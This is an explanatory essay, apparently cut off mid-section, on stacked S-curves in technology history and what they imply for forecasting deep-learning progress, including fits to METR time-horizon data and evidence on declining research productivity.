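# Stacked S-curves: how long technological trends outlast the technologies behind them, and what that implies for deep learning

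## What S-curves, technological paradigms and stacked S-curves are

The amount of computing that a fixed sum of money could buy kept rising over the twentieth century, even though engineers changed the underlying technology four times. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil plotted 49 famous calculators and computers by instructions per second per $1,000, at constant prices. The oldest were mechanical calculators like those used in the 1890 US census. Later machines used relays (switches that an electric current opens and closes), then vacuum tubes, then separate transistors, and finally integrated circuits, which hold many transistors on one chip. He estimated that speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. At that first rate, speed per dollar grew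 about ten-thousandfold in the forty years to 1950, before anyone had built a computer out of transistors.

The *trend metric* is the quantity whose growth people follow over decades, here speed per dollar. Each technology behind that growth lasted for less time than the trend. Engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could shrink them no further, as Kurzweil told an *Information Technology Symposium* (2000). They had reached a *limit*, a level that a technology cannot pass, or cannot pass at acceptable cost. The transistor then continued the trend, which makes it the *successor*, and the industry's move from tubes to transistors was a *switch*. An *S-curve* is a path of improvement that starts slowly, speeds up and then flattens towards a limit. S-curves are *stacked* when several follow one another and the trend metric keeps rising across the whole series.

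The pattern has become part of a dispute about whether rapid progress in artificial intelligence will continue or slow down. AI has improved quickly since about 2012 through one broad technology, deep learning, and both sides appeal to the history of earlier technologies.

### The shape of a single curve

The simplest mathematical S-curve is the logistic function. It gives performance at time t as L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m))), where L is the limit, k sets the speed of growth and m is the midpoint. Long before m, the curve is nearly exponential, growing by about the same percentage every year. At m, the inflection point, performance is half of L and the yearly gain is largest. After that, each year adds less than the one before.

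It is hard to tell from the early part of such a curve where growth will level off. The formula there is almost exactly L × e^(k(t − m)), so a high limit with a late midpoint fits the data just as well as a low limit with an early one. The two cases become distinguishable only once growth starts to slow, and by then the forecast is much less useful. Real technologies don't necessarily follow the logistic formula, and how closely they do has to be tested against data.

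The business writer Richard Foster, in a 1986 book that made the S-curve popular among managers, plotted performance against research effort instead of time. Gans, Kearney and colleagues (2020), in *Choosing Technology*, explain his reasoning. Early effort goes into learning, experiments and dead ends, so measured performance hardly improves. Then firms begin to exploit what they have learned, and each unit of research brings a large improvement. The gains taper off as the technology nears its physical or architectural limits, a stage called the *exhaustion of returns*. The economist and physicist Robert Ayres (1987), in *The Industry-Technology Life Cycle*, defines a technology's life as the period from a major breakthrough to the next major barrier, which excludes the years of failed attempts before the breakthrough.

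The choice of axis matters. Performance can rise in a straight line against time even while each extra dollar of research achieves less, if the industry keeps increasing its research budget.

Gans and colleagues also object to Foster. If the curve bends because firms move from exploring to exploiting, its height depends partly on when they choose to move, and a plateau need not reflect a physical limit. Their example is electric cars. Better Place and Tesla both bet on lithium-ion batteries in the late 2000s. Better Place took the batteries largely as they were and built stations for swapping them. It sold fewer than 1,500 cars and went into liquidation in 2013. Tesla spent longer improving the batteries and their manufacture, and between 2010 and 2018 the cost of lithium-ion batteries fell by 90%. The two firms differed in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence on its own, but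 it does show that a company can stall before its technology reaches its limit.

### Better products and more users

People also use "S-curve" for adoption curves, which track a product's users or market share as it spreads through a population. *Patterns of Change*, a study of technological substitution in the United States, describes how new technologies gain market share along S-shaped curves as they replace old ones. The argument about deep learning concerns performance curves, which track how good or how cheap the technology itself is.

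Adoption has an obvious ceiling, since no more than 100% of households can own a refrigerator, but forecasters still misjudge where it will level off. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts how the forecaster Theodore Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use in the early 2000s and expected it to level off at around 72%. In the United States it is now about 92%. Modis had offered the number as a rough illustration, but it was too low even though internet use suits the method unusually well. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026), an Oxford thesis on the energy transition, also identifies biases in the standard ways of fitting such curves. Performance is harder to forecast than adoption because it rarely has a known maximum.

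It is easy to confuse adoption curves with performance curves. Crawford (2020), in an essay on whether progress is slowing, gives a clear statement of stacking when he says that every technology, if defined narrowly enough, goes through an S-curve, and that growth over centuries comes from layering many of them. But his example is electricity, which he says levelled off in the early twentieth century because power and lighting had spread to the whole country. Adoption slowed because there were few new customers left, while generating equipment went on improving for decades. Ayres (2006), in *Turning point*, places the great gains in the efficiency of American power generation before 1970, with a slowdown after that.

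### Technological paradigms

Shrinking a vacuum tube and replacing it with a transistor both raise the trend metric, but they are different kinds of change. The usual terms for this difference come from the economist Giovanni Dosi's *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories* (1982). A *technological paradigm* is a shared way of solving a class of problems, with its own physical principle, methods and criteria for progress. A *technological trajectory* is the line of improvement that engineers follow within a paradigm. Most innovation follows an existing trajectory rather than opening a new one.

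Dosi argued that technical and economic forces together produce a paradigm, a position between two older theories. According to the STEPS Centre's summary of his paper, "demand-pull" theories treated technical progress as a choice among existing technologies, and "technology-push" theories left out economic activity.

He borrowed the word from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science. In Kuhn's account, as Slate Star Codex's *Paradigms All The Way Down* retells it, scientists accumulate facts within one framework until a contradictory one replaces it, though many of the old facts survive with a little translation. Technology also has long stretches of work on agreed problems, with breaks between them. Tube engineers knew what a better tube would look like, but that knowledge was of limited help in making transistors. Contradictory theories cannot both be true, but tubes and transistors both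 work, and buyers choose between them on price and performance, so an old technology can stay on sale for years beside its successor.

A new product generation, by contrast, improves the execution of the same principle. *Technological Paradigms and the Measurement of Innovation* proposes a formal definition of a paradigm partly to distinguish such products from radical innovations. Kurzweil made the same distinction at the symposium when he said that "a transistor is not a tiny tube".

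The boundary between paradigms can be unclear, though. Kurzweil lists separate transistors and integrated circuits as two of his five computing paradigms, although they share a physical principle and differ mainly in how manufacturers made and connected the parts. Someone who requires a new principle for each switch would count three switches where Kurzweil counts four. Paradigms also nest, and a distinct approach inside a broader paradigm is a *sub-paradigm*. The definition of a switch matters because anyone who accepts small enough changes will find stacked S-curves in every technology that ever improved.

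### Where the idea of stacking came from

Technological forecasting became a recognised field in the 1960s. Jantsch surveyed its techniques for the OECD in *Technological forecasting in perspective* (1967), and Ayres published a book on the field two years later. One technique was the envelope curve. François Hetman describes the procedure in *Methods of Technological Forecasting* (1977), a guide commissioned by NATO's aerospace research group. The forecaster picks a function, such as moving people fast, and plots a life-cycle curve against time for each technical system that has performed it. The curves overlap, and the forecaster draws one line that touches each of them in turn and extends it into the future.

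The method was attractive because it let forecasts extend past the limits of existing technology. Hetman's example for speed runs from express trains and cars through piston-engined and jet aircraft to chemical rockets, and then on to nuclear rockets and interstellar spacecraft. Those last two illustrate the risk, because nobody had flown them and the method could not show that anybody would.

Hetman acknowledged that the technique assumed that technological development has a kind of inertia and that the newest system takes over before its predecessor has used up its possibilities. He noted that many published envelopes were straight lines on a logarithmic scale, meaning exponential growth, but he expected the envelope to flatten into a logistic curve in the long run. He also complained that the literature had been reusing the same examples for a decade.

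Foster turned the S-curve into advice for companies. Drawing on cases as different as artificial hearts and tyre cords, he argued that a firm that tracked its returns on research could see a plateau coming and prepare to move to another curve. He saw that each unit of effort was improving memory chips less than before, and forecast that competitive advantage would shift from chip makers to software companies, as Gans and colleagues note it did.

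Kurzweil made the boldest version of the claim. Hetman's forecasters assumed that a successor would turn up, but Kurzweil treated its arrival as a law. In his account, a paradigm gives exponential growth until it "exhausts its potential", then a paradigm shift occurs and the growth continues. He predicted that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, would end by 2019 at the latest, and told readers not to bet on computing slowing down when it did. At the symposium he said that at least twenty paradigms were available to take over, although nobody could tell in advance which one would.

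Kurzweil's evidence is weaker than his claim. A chart of famous machines shows the technologies that took over, but leaves out trends that ended because nothing replaced the technologies they depended on. Modis, whom Fisher and Severini describe as the closest thing to a leading opponent of Kurzweil's view, argues that anything under competitive pressure meets natural limits, so the supposed exponential may be the middle of one larger S-curve. Kurzweil replied that they disagree only about how long the levelling-off will take. This is a significant concession, because timing is central to a forecast. Ayres, who had defended envelope curves in earlier work, wrote in 2006 that he could no longer take exponential economic growth up to 2100 for granted.

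### Deep learning in plain words

A *neural network* is a large calculation built from many simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes a new number on. To train the network, a computer runs it on examples, measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error, repeating the process many times. Deep learning means doing this with many layers of units. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, which developers can increase by using more chips or running them longer.

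The *transformer*, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, is a neural network design. It breaks text into small pieces and calculates how much each piece should count in interpreting the others. During training it does this for all the pieces of a passage at once, which suits chips that perform many operations in parallel. Most large language models use this design. In Dosi's terms, deep learning is a paradigm and the transformer is a sub-paradigm within it.

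A *reasoning model* is a language model that writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. It gets further training, largely through rewards for correct answers to problems with checkable solutions. Writing out the steps takes extra computation on each question, in addition to the compute used in training.

### The argument

Applied to AI, the history of stacked S-curves yields an argument with five premises, the fourth of which is an inference from the first three:

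1. Returns within any one technology run out.
2. Long trends lasted because successors arrived in time.
3. Deep learning's progress is a trend of this kind.
4. So its continuation needs further switches.
5. Incremental research, even when automated and abundant, will not find them.

If all five hold, AI progress will slow unless somebody finds a successor by other means. The first two premises are about the past, and the usual opponents agree on much of them. Kurzweil and Modis both think that individual technologies level off. So does the blogger Scott Alexander, whose Astral Codex Ten essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) criticizes people who use this point to dismiss AI forecasts. ("Sigmoid" is another word for an S-shaped curve.) Defenders and critics disagree mostly about premises 3 to 5.

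Even the shape of the recent data relevant to premise 3 is disputed. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a sigmoid to capability measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and concluded that the inflection point had already passed. METR's own sigmoid fits had put it far in the future. Alexander reports that the next model released broke away from the flattening curve, as one would expect if the bend was never in the data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models, on three of four capability metrics. A believer in stacking can read that as a new S-curve starting on top of an old one, but a critic can answer that reasoning models are still neural networks, so a single technology has kept improving.

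Premise 4 has no date, and it matters a great deal whether a trend needs a switch next year or in twenty years. Alexander suggests that people who distrust detailed models of AI progress assume a trend will last about as long again as it already has, which for AI gave him roughly seven more years. That rule uses no information about limits or successors. Part of the disagreement is whether the history of other technologies justifies anything more precise.

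Premise 5 depends on what kind of work produces a successor. *Incremental research* improves an existing approach without replacing its central principle. *Automated researchers* are AI systems that propose, run and interpret research with little human help. Kurzweil expected them to speed up discovery so much that a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent and a thousand times faster than today's, would make one year "like a millennium". Ayres's history suggests a reason to doubt this. Seventeenth-century scientists, including Newton, already knew that navigation at sea needed a clock that a ship's motion would not disturb. The solution, a spring-driven chronometer, required good spring steel, which nobody could easily make until the 1740s.

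## How successive S-curves can add up to a steady exponential

Stacked S-curves produce growth at a constant rate only if successors arrive regularly and each raises performance by about the same factor. But a single S-curve also looks like a steady exponential for much of its length, so we can't tell from a long run of constant growth alone whether several technologies replaced one another or one technology is still far from its limit.

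### What early data can determine

In the logistic function, L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m))), L is the ceiling, m the midpoint and k the early growth rate: at k = 0.69 a year, performance starts out doubling annually. The early, nearly exponential stretch can be written as (L × e^(−km)) × e^(kt), so measurements from it determine k and the combination L × e^(−km), but they cannot separate L from m. Someone who raises the ceiling a hundredfold can keep the same fit by moving the midpoint later by ln(100)/k, which is 6.6 years if performance doubles annually. Here are two such curves beside an exponential with no ceiling:

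| Year | Ceiling 100, midpoint at year 10 | Ceiling 10,000, midpoint at year 16.6 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.098 | 0.098 | 0.098 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| 8 | 20 | 25 | 25 |
| 10 | 50 | 99 | 100 |
| 15 | 97 | 2,424 | 3,200 |

At year 5 the first two columns differ by 3%, although one ceiling is a hundred times the other. A logistic curve falls below its early exponential by exactly the share of the ceiling it has reached, so at 20% of the ceiling it is 20% below the exponential. Even at the inflection point it is only one doubling behind, a gap that noisy measurements can easily hide. METR publishes its capability measurements on the page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, where it gives this as a reason for not fitting a logistic curve to them. Small differences in the early data, it says, produce "wildly different asymptotes".

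### A successor every five years

If each successor multiplies performance by ten and one arrives every five years, the trend grows by about 58% a year (10^(1/5) ≈ 1.58). If one successor takes ten years instead, growth over that decade falls to about 26% a year (10^(1/10) ≈ 1.26). Growth slows just as much over five years if a successor arrives on schedule but improves performance only 3.2-fold (the square root of ten).

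After the delay, growth returns to 58% a year, but performance stays at a tenth of what it would have been on the old trend, unless later successors come early. Six successors in 35 years, one of them five years late, still give average growth of 48% a year, so a forecaster who drew a single line through the whole period could miss that growth had more than halved for a decade.

The trend's smoothness depends on how quickly each new technology improves. If each one delivers most of its tenfold gain within two years, the trend looks like a staircase on a logarithmic scale. Slower curves overlap, which makes the trend close to a straight line.

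This assumes that gains multiply. Suppose instead that each successor adds nine units to a starting level of one. The first still takes performance from 1 to 10, growth of 58% a year. The second takes it from 10 to 19, only 14% a year, and the third from 19 to 28, or 8% a year. After thirty years and six successors, one every five years, performance reaches 55, compared with a million if gains multiply. Additive steps would sustain 58% annual growth only if each were ten times as large as the last.

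Gains multiply when improvements act together on the same output. A processor that does twice as much in each cycle and runs twice as many cycles a second does four times the work. By contrast, a second factory only adds its own production. When a new technology replaces the old one outright, the gain depends on the ratio between their ceilings.

### Capability as a product of two S-curves

Ge and colleagues apply the multiplying case to language models. They treat a model's overall capability h as

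h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning),

where γ₁ and γ₂ are constants that they estimate from data. Base capability covers the training on large amounts of text and other work that does not concern reasoning. The reasoning term applies only to reasoning models, so for all others the bracket equals 1. In the main version, base and reasoning are both logistic functions of a model's release date. The two should multiply, they argue, because reasoning cannot exist without a strong base model and greatly increases what such a model can do. In their account, base capability grew exponentially until further scaling became too expensive, and reasoning, which arrived with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, then kept overall growth going.

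They also prove a theorem about products of this general kind. Take n components, each a logistic curve with ceiling 1, and space their inflection points evenly, α apart, with α at least 2:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − nα), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

For x below zero, before any component has reached its inflection point, f grows like e^(nx). Between the first and last inflection points, f is roughly exp(−(α/2)(n − x/α)²). After the last inflection point, f stays between ¼ and 1.

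The proof relies on each component being nearly exponential before its inflection point and nearly constant after it. The growth rate at any moment therefore roughly equals the number of components that have not yet reached their inflection points. With four components, it starts at 4 per unit of time and drops to 3, 2, 1 and finally 0. On a logarithmic scale, the curve flattens as it rises. Ge and colleagues describe the middle stage as continued exponential progress, though they add that the base of the exponential shrinks throughout. For growth to stay steady, a new component would have to join each time an old one passed its inflection point.

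In the theorem, every component contributes growth from the start, even one whose inflection point is far in the future, but a real technology can't contribute before it is invented. The equation for h avoids this problem because its bracket stays at 1 until reasoning models exist. A product of such brackets, each rising from 1 to 10 and spaced five years apart, grows at an average of 58% a year for as long as new ones arrive. The gradual slowdown in the theorem therefore comes partly from the form of its components. In both versions, growth ends after the last component.

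### The fit to METR's time horizons

To estimate their model, Ge and colleagues needed a measure of capability with no maximum. A test score cannot go above 100%, so it eventually flattens even if the technology keeps improving. METR's time horizon has no such limit. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) timed experts on software tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. For each model, they fitted a curve of the chance of success against the logarithm of the time the experts took. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in expert time, at which the curve predicts it would succeed half the time. For OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, it was about 110 minutes.

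The horizon measures task difficulty by how long the work takes people, not how long the AI runs. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model also doesn't have an even chance of success on every task at its horizon. GPT-5's horizon is 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR's researchers plotted the logarithm of the horizon against release date and found a nearly straight line, with the horizon doubling about every seven months since 2019.

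Ge and colleagues fitted two curves to the horizons of the 15 models that had been the best of their time, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The first, a single logistic curve, had its inflection point on 6 June 2025. The second, the product model, put the inflection point of base capability at 21 November 2024 and that of reasoning at 6 June 2026. The product model stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and flattens afterwards, so the choice of equation moved the estimated slowdown by about a year.

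The single logistic curve had by far the smallest mean squared error, at 27. The product of logistic curves had 204, METR's exponential 340, and a version of the product model with exponential components 2,875. This comparison is less informative than it looks because the curves had different targets. Ge and colleagues chose the single logistic curve to minimise exactly this error, METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon, and the product models aimed to predict success on individual tasks. With the same target, the product of exponentials could hardly do worse than METR's exponential, since it can imitate that curve almost perfectly if the reasoning term is close to zero, yet its error here is eight times as large.

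The inflection date also depends on how error is measured. If it is measured in minutes, misjudging GPT-4's four-minute horizon by a factor of two counts less than a tenth as much as misjudging GPT-5's by 10%, so the single curve depends almost entirely on the eight models released from September 2024 onwards. If it is measured on a logarithmic scale, the older models count just as much, and they pull the fit towards a straight line.

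Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of these weaknesses. They tested every curve on the same data they fitted it to, their models have more parameters than METR's, and they call the comparison of errors unfair. They have not validated the assumption that the components multiply, and their two components omit much else that changed, such as data, architecture and training methods. They consider continued exponential growth plausible and say they want to show that existing forecasts are fragile, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own. Their best point is that METR, by extrapolating, implicitly predicts that breakthroughs will keep coming.

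### What later models did

The single logistic curve failed quickly. The best models of mid-2025 had horizons of around two hours, and a logistic curve's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point, so this one should have levelled off at roughly four hours. In December 2025, after the last model in the paper's data but before the date on the preprint, METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its measurements. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its horizon as about five hours. Claude Opus 4.6, the next model after the preprint, reached about twelve hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. Even the bottom of that interval is above the implied ceiling. METR had enlarged its set of tasks in the meantime, so the comparison is inexact, but that change is unlikely to explain a threefold gap.

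Extrapolating the exponential also gave too low a forecast. In January 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, slightly above the long-run trend. By early March, she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

The product model was meant to agree with METR's trend until July 2026, so a fairer test is to compare it with later results. A seven-month doubling from GPT-5's horizon in August 2025 gives about seven hours by July 2026. With base capability nearly flat and reasoning at its midpoint, perhaps one more doubling was left, which puts the ceiling somewhere near 14 hours. In November 2026 METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of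 Human Work*, which cites The Information, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. That is tenfold growth a year, compared with a little over threefold for a seven-month doubling.

An essay from early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, had already noted the faster pace and expected it to be temporary. It argued that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training through rewards) took up a sizeable share of spending on compute. A causal argument like this is a better kind of reason to expect a slowdown than the shape of the past data, though no slowdown had appeared by November. Separate measurements of cybersecurity tasks also point to acceleration. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the British government's AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026 that horizons at 80% reliability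 had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, performed well above the faster trend.

Ge and colleagues could defend their forecast by noting that they predicted a plateau only in the absence of another breakthrough as large as reasoning, and perhaps one arrived during 2026. But that defence needs evidence of the breakthrough other than the horizons themselves, because if every continued rise counts as proof of a new component, the product model fits any history. The later results refute the dates that Ge and colleagues fitted but leave open whether AI progress consists of several S-curves.

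### How well time horizons measure progress

A bend in the chart could also come from the tasks. METR's method assumes that the difficulty of a task for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time it takes a person. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and estimated the relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They found it close to straight except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks that take people longer are hardly any more difficult for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

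Nguyen and Fithian tested their two statistical models by fitting them to some families of tasks and predicting success on others. Both did better than METR's approach on all twelve scores. Most of the improvement is for AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, largely from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest AI models, the old and new methods give nearly the same results, so the reanalysis adds no support for the early inflection dates.

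Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, as one number based on its results across all the tasks. After rescaling, these abilities match the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend, and their estimates don't use release dates. But ability on this scale rises along a roughly straight line over time, and the growth becomes exponential only when it is converted into human minutes. If there is another range of longer tasks where the ability required barely rises with task length, horizons will leap there without a matching leap in ability. Where the ability required rises steeply, horizons would appear to plateau even if the models kept improving at the same pace.

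Nobody has good data on the conversion at the lengths that now matter. The tasks in the reanalysis go up to about 30 hours, and METR lacked valid human timings for 29% of them, so it used an expert's estimate instead. Cotra notes that the long tasks rely on such estimates more often. When METR (2026) released the larger set of tasks, it conceded that relatively few of them were beyond the latest models, and in May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update therefore added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

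Models did less well on open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its researchers judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, so models may be improving more slowly elsewhere than on METR's original tasks.

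The technology writer Ramez Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), comparing METR-style horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. He finds that at 80% reliability, the METR-style horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived the METR-style horizons from a broader capability index, so they are not METR's own measurements, and a constant gap of any size would leave the growth rate unchanged. But he also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. This finding covers only four months at one company. If the gap keeps widening, however, the steady exponential will describe well-specified, checkable tasks much better than it describes research.

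## Why returns fall within a technology

Premise 1, that returns within any one technology run out, combines the claim that measured performance flattens with the claim that each further unit of research brings a smaller improvement. The evidence for falling research returns is much better than the evidence for a predictable plateau.

### Whether single technologies trace S-curves

Sood and Tellis (2005), in *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation*, looked for S-curves in 14 technologies from four markets: computer memory, display monitors, desktop printers and data transfer. To decide where one technology ends and the next begins, they defined a *platform technology* as one that rests on a scientific principle distinctly different from those of existing technologies. Magnetic and optical storage are therefore two platforms, while floppy disks and hard disks share one.

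They concluded that the results "contradict the prediction of a single S-curve". Performance tended to stay flat for long periods and then improve in a sharp step. New technologies also did not reliably overtake old ones and stay ahead. Some rivals' paths crossed more than once, and others never crossed.

When a technology improves in steps, a plateau doesn't reliably show that it is finished, because the next jump isn't visible in the data beforehand. Mohn (1972) found an extreme case in typesetting. The speed of Linotype machines, which cast lines of type from hot metal, rose quickly from 1886 and then stayed at roughly 10,000 characters an hour until about 1960, when it surged again. Gas lighting also improved late. After Edison introduced his electric lamp, the gas industry developed an incandescent mantle that made gas lights nearly three times as efficient.

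Basnet and Magee (2016) report in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* that performance usually grows exponentially with time, without flattening, at rates that vary greatly between technological domains. This growth could still level off later, since the early part of an S-curve is also nearly exponential.

S-curves are also poor forecasting tools. *Beyond S-curves* (Glavackij, Percia David and colleagues, 2022) compared them with ARIMA, a standard statistical method that extrapolates a series from its own past values. The two were about equally accurate for most technologies, but for a few emerging ones the S-curve's error was around a hundred times larger. The data were counts of research papers, which measure activity in a field rather than how well its technology performs, so the comparison provides little evidence about physical or economic ceilings.

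### Time, effort and the definition of a technology

Sood and Tellis followed performance over time, whereas Foster's S-curve plots it against research effort, and the two curves can have quite different shapes. If a technology improves by 10 points each time total research spending on it doubles, its returns to spending fall steeply. After an initial $1 million of spending, the first 10-point gain costs another $1 million and the tenth costs $512 million.

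The shape of the curve over time depends on the budget. If cumulative spending doubles every two years, performance rises in a straight line, by 5 points a year. If the industry spends a constant $1 million a year, successive gains of 10 points take one year, then two, then four, and the curve flattens. If funding stops for a decade and then resumes, the curve has a plateau followed by a jump. The relation between research and performance is the same in all three cases, so steps over time are compatible with Foster's curve.

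Some technologies may plateau because firms expect them to. Christensen (1992), in *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve. Part I*, found that individual components followed S-curves, but that progress flattened at particular firms and not across the industry. Some firms got far more performance out of the same components than others. He suggested that forecasting a technology's maturity could itself cause progress to stall, since a firm that expects little from further research has a reason to stop funding it.

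The claim that returns fall within a technology can also be made true by definition. If we end a technology's life wherever its curve flattens, and call whatever follows a new technology, then returns run out in every technology. The Linotype's surge around 1960 would become a second S-curve, and no history could count against premise 1. Ayres's definition, on which a technology lasts from one breakthrough to the next major barrier, carries this risk.

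Sood and Tellis avoid circular reasoning by identifying a platform by its scientific principle before they look at its performance. But a platform defined this way can contain many smaller changes in parts and materials, each of which might have its own S-curve, and a series of those curves would look like steps. A defender of S-curves can therefore accept their data and apply the claim to components instead of platforms. The argument about AI, however, depends on the claim holding for platforms. If a platform can outlast many plateaus in its components, a plateau in deep learning would not show that the field had to leave deep learning.

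Returns can fall for at least three reasons, and the prospects for further progress depend on which one applies. A physical limit rules out further progress, however many people work on it. If the remaining ideas are harder to find, a growing research budget can keep progress steady for as long as somebody will pay for it. If researchers have crowded into one approach, returns could improve without extra money if some of them worked on something else.

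### Physical limits

Phthalic anhydride, an ingredient of plastics, can be made from naphthalene, but progress in that process eventually stopped completely, according to a lecture on S-curves published by MIT OpenCourseWare. A naphthalene molecule has ten carbon atoms and a phthalic anhydride molecule has eight, so the process wastes two of every ten. Even a perfect factory would get only about 1.16 kilograms of product from each kilogram of naphthalene. Ortho-xylene, another raw material, has eight carbon atoms, all of which can end up in the product, and its maximum yield is about 1.40 kilograms per kilogram.

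A chemist could calculate both numbers without any performance data. The ceiling depends on the raw material, not the task, so switching materials raised it by a fifth. The resolution limits of optical systems have set similar ceilings in chip manufacturing. But few technologies have a ceiling as easy to calculate as naphthalene's, and many stall well below their theoretical maximum because the last improvements would cost too much.

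### Ideas that get harder to find

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) presents the best-known evidence that ideas do get harder to find. It defines research productivity as the growth rate of whatever the researchers are trying to improve, divided by the number of researchers. If research productivity were constant, a constant number of researchers could keep a trend growing by the same percentage every year.

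Companies report their research spending more often than their number of researchers, so Bloom and colleagues divide the spending by the average income of men with a university degree. This gives the number of graduates the money could have hired, with spending on laboratory equipment counted as extra people. The method also allows for the possibility that firms hire the best researchers first, because less able recruits should earn less and so count for less.

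For Moore's law, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" added up the semiconductor research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but the effective number of researchers grew 18-fold. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year, which halves it about every ten years.

The size of the fall depends on which research is counted. A narrow measure, which weights each firm's spending by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors, gives a factor of 8, and a broad measure gives 26. Counting only Intel gives 347, but Intel accounted for just 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so that figure mostly reflects the company's growth from almost nothing.

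An 18-fold fall sounds like severe exhaustion, but over those 43 years transistor counts also doubled more than 21 times. To separate the two, Bloom and colleagues use the equation

growth rate of A = α × A^(−β) × S,

where A is the level of the technology, S is the number of researchers and α is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly research gets harder as the technology improves. For chips it is about 0.2, so each doubling of the transistor count raised the number of researchers needed for the next one by about 15% (2^0.2 ≈ 1.15). For the productivity of the whole US economy, β is 3.4, and each doubling makes further growth about ten times as hard to sustain. By this measure, chip research ran into diminishing returns much more slowly than research in general. It has such a large total fall because the industry pushed the technology so far.

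Bloom and colleagues' conclusion depends on how they count ideas. They define an idea as whatever raises performance by a fixed percentage. If an idea were instead whatever adds a fixed number of transistors, their conclusion would reverse. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors that the industry added to a chip each year grew about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014. The number of researchers grew 18-fold, so the number of transistors added per researcher grew over 160,000-fold. The economists concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title for their paper. Their measure is the right one for stacked S-curves, because the argument is about exponential trends, but their result does not show that researchers became less inventive.

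A second objection, close to the idea of stacking itself, is that research may get harder within each line of products while new lines, such as electric power after steam, keep restoring the returns. Bloom and colleagues reply with data on the whole economy, which should include the gains from new lines. Research effort in the United States has grown 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth has, if anything, slowed, so research productivity fell by a factor of 41. A follow-up by the economists Boeing and Hünermund (2020), cited by the blog Nintil, extends the finding beyond the United States.

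They concede that finding new product lines might be no harder than before if all the additional researchers went into improving existing products and the number looking for new ones stayed constant. They think this is unlikely, because nobody has explained why that number would stay constant in a growing economy. Nobody has measured the two kinds of research separately, though anyone who expects new technologies to succeed the old ones would need those measurements.

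Moore's law is also an imperfect test of premise 1, because transistor counts grew through several changes in materials, equipment and design. The 18-fold rise in research effort was needed to sustain the whole trend, including these successor technologies. If each successor had fully restored the old returns, growth should have sped up as the research workforce multiplied. It didn't, so the successors offset only some of the growing difficulty.

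Cancer research shows hints of the full S-shape when progress is plotted against effort. Its productivity, measured as years of life saved per 100,000 people for each published clinical trial, rose from 1975 until the mid-1980s, then fell from more than eight to just over one by 2006. Bloom and colleagues suggest that in some areas ideas may get easier to find before they get harder. But cancer research covers many treatments, and the number of publications is a crude measure of effort.

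### How incremental work uses up opportunity

Bloom and colleagues measure how research gets harder but don't explain why. The economist Ola Olsson proposed a mechanism in which ideas are points in a space and inventors create new ideas by combining existing ones. Each new idea lies somewhere between the ideas it combines. *Technological opportunity* is the unfilled space that inventors can still reach this way. *Entrepreneurship as Recombinant Growth* (Olsson and Frey, 2002) shows that this process eventually fills that space.

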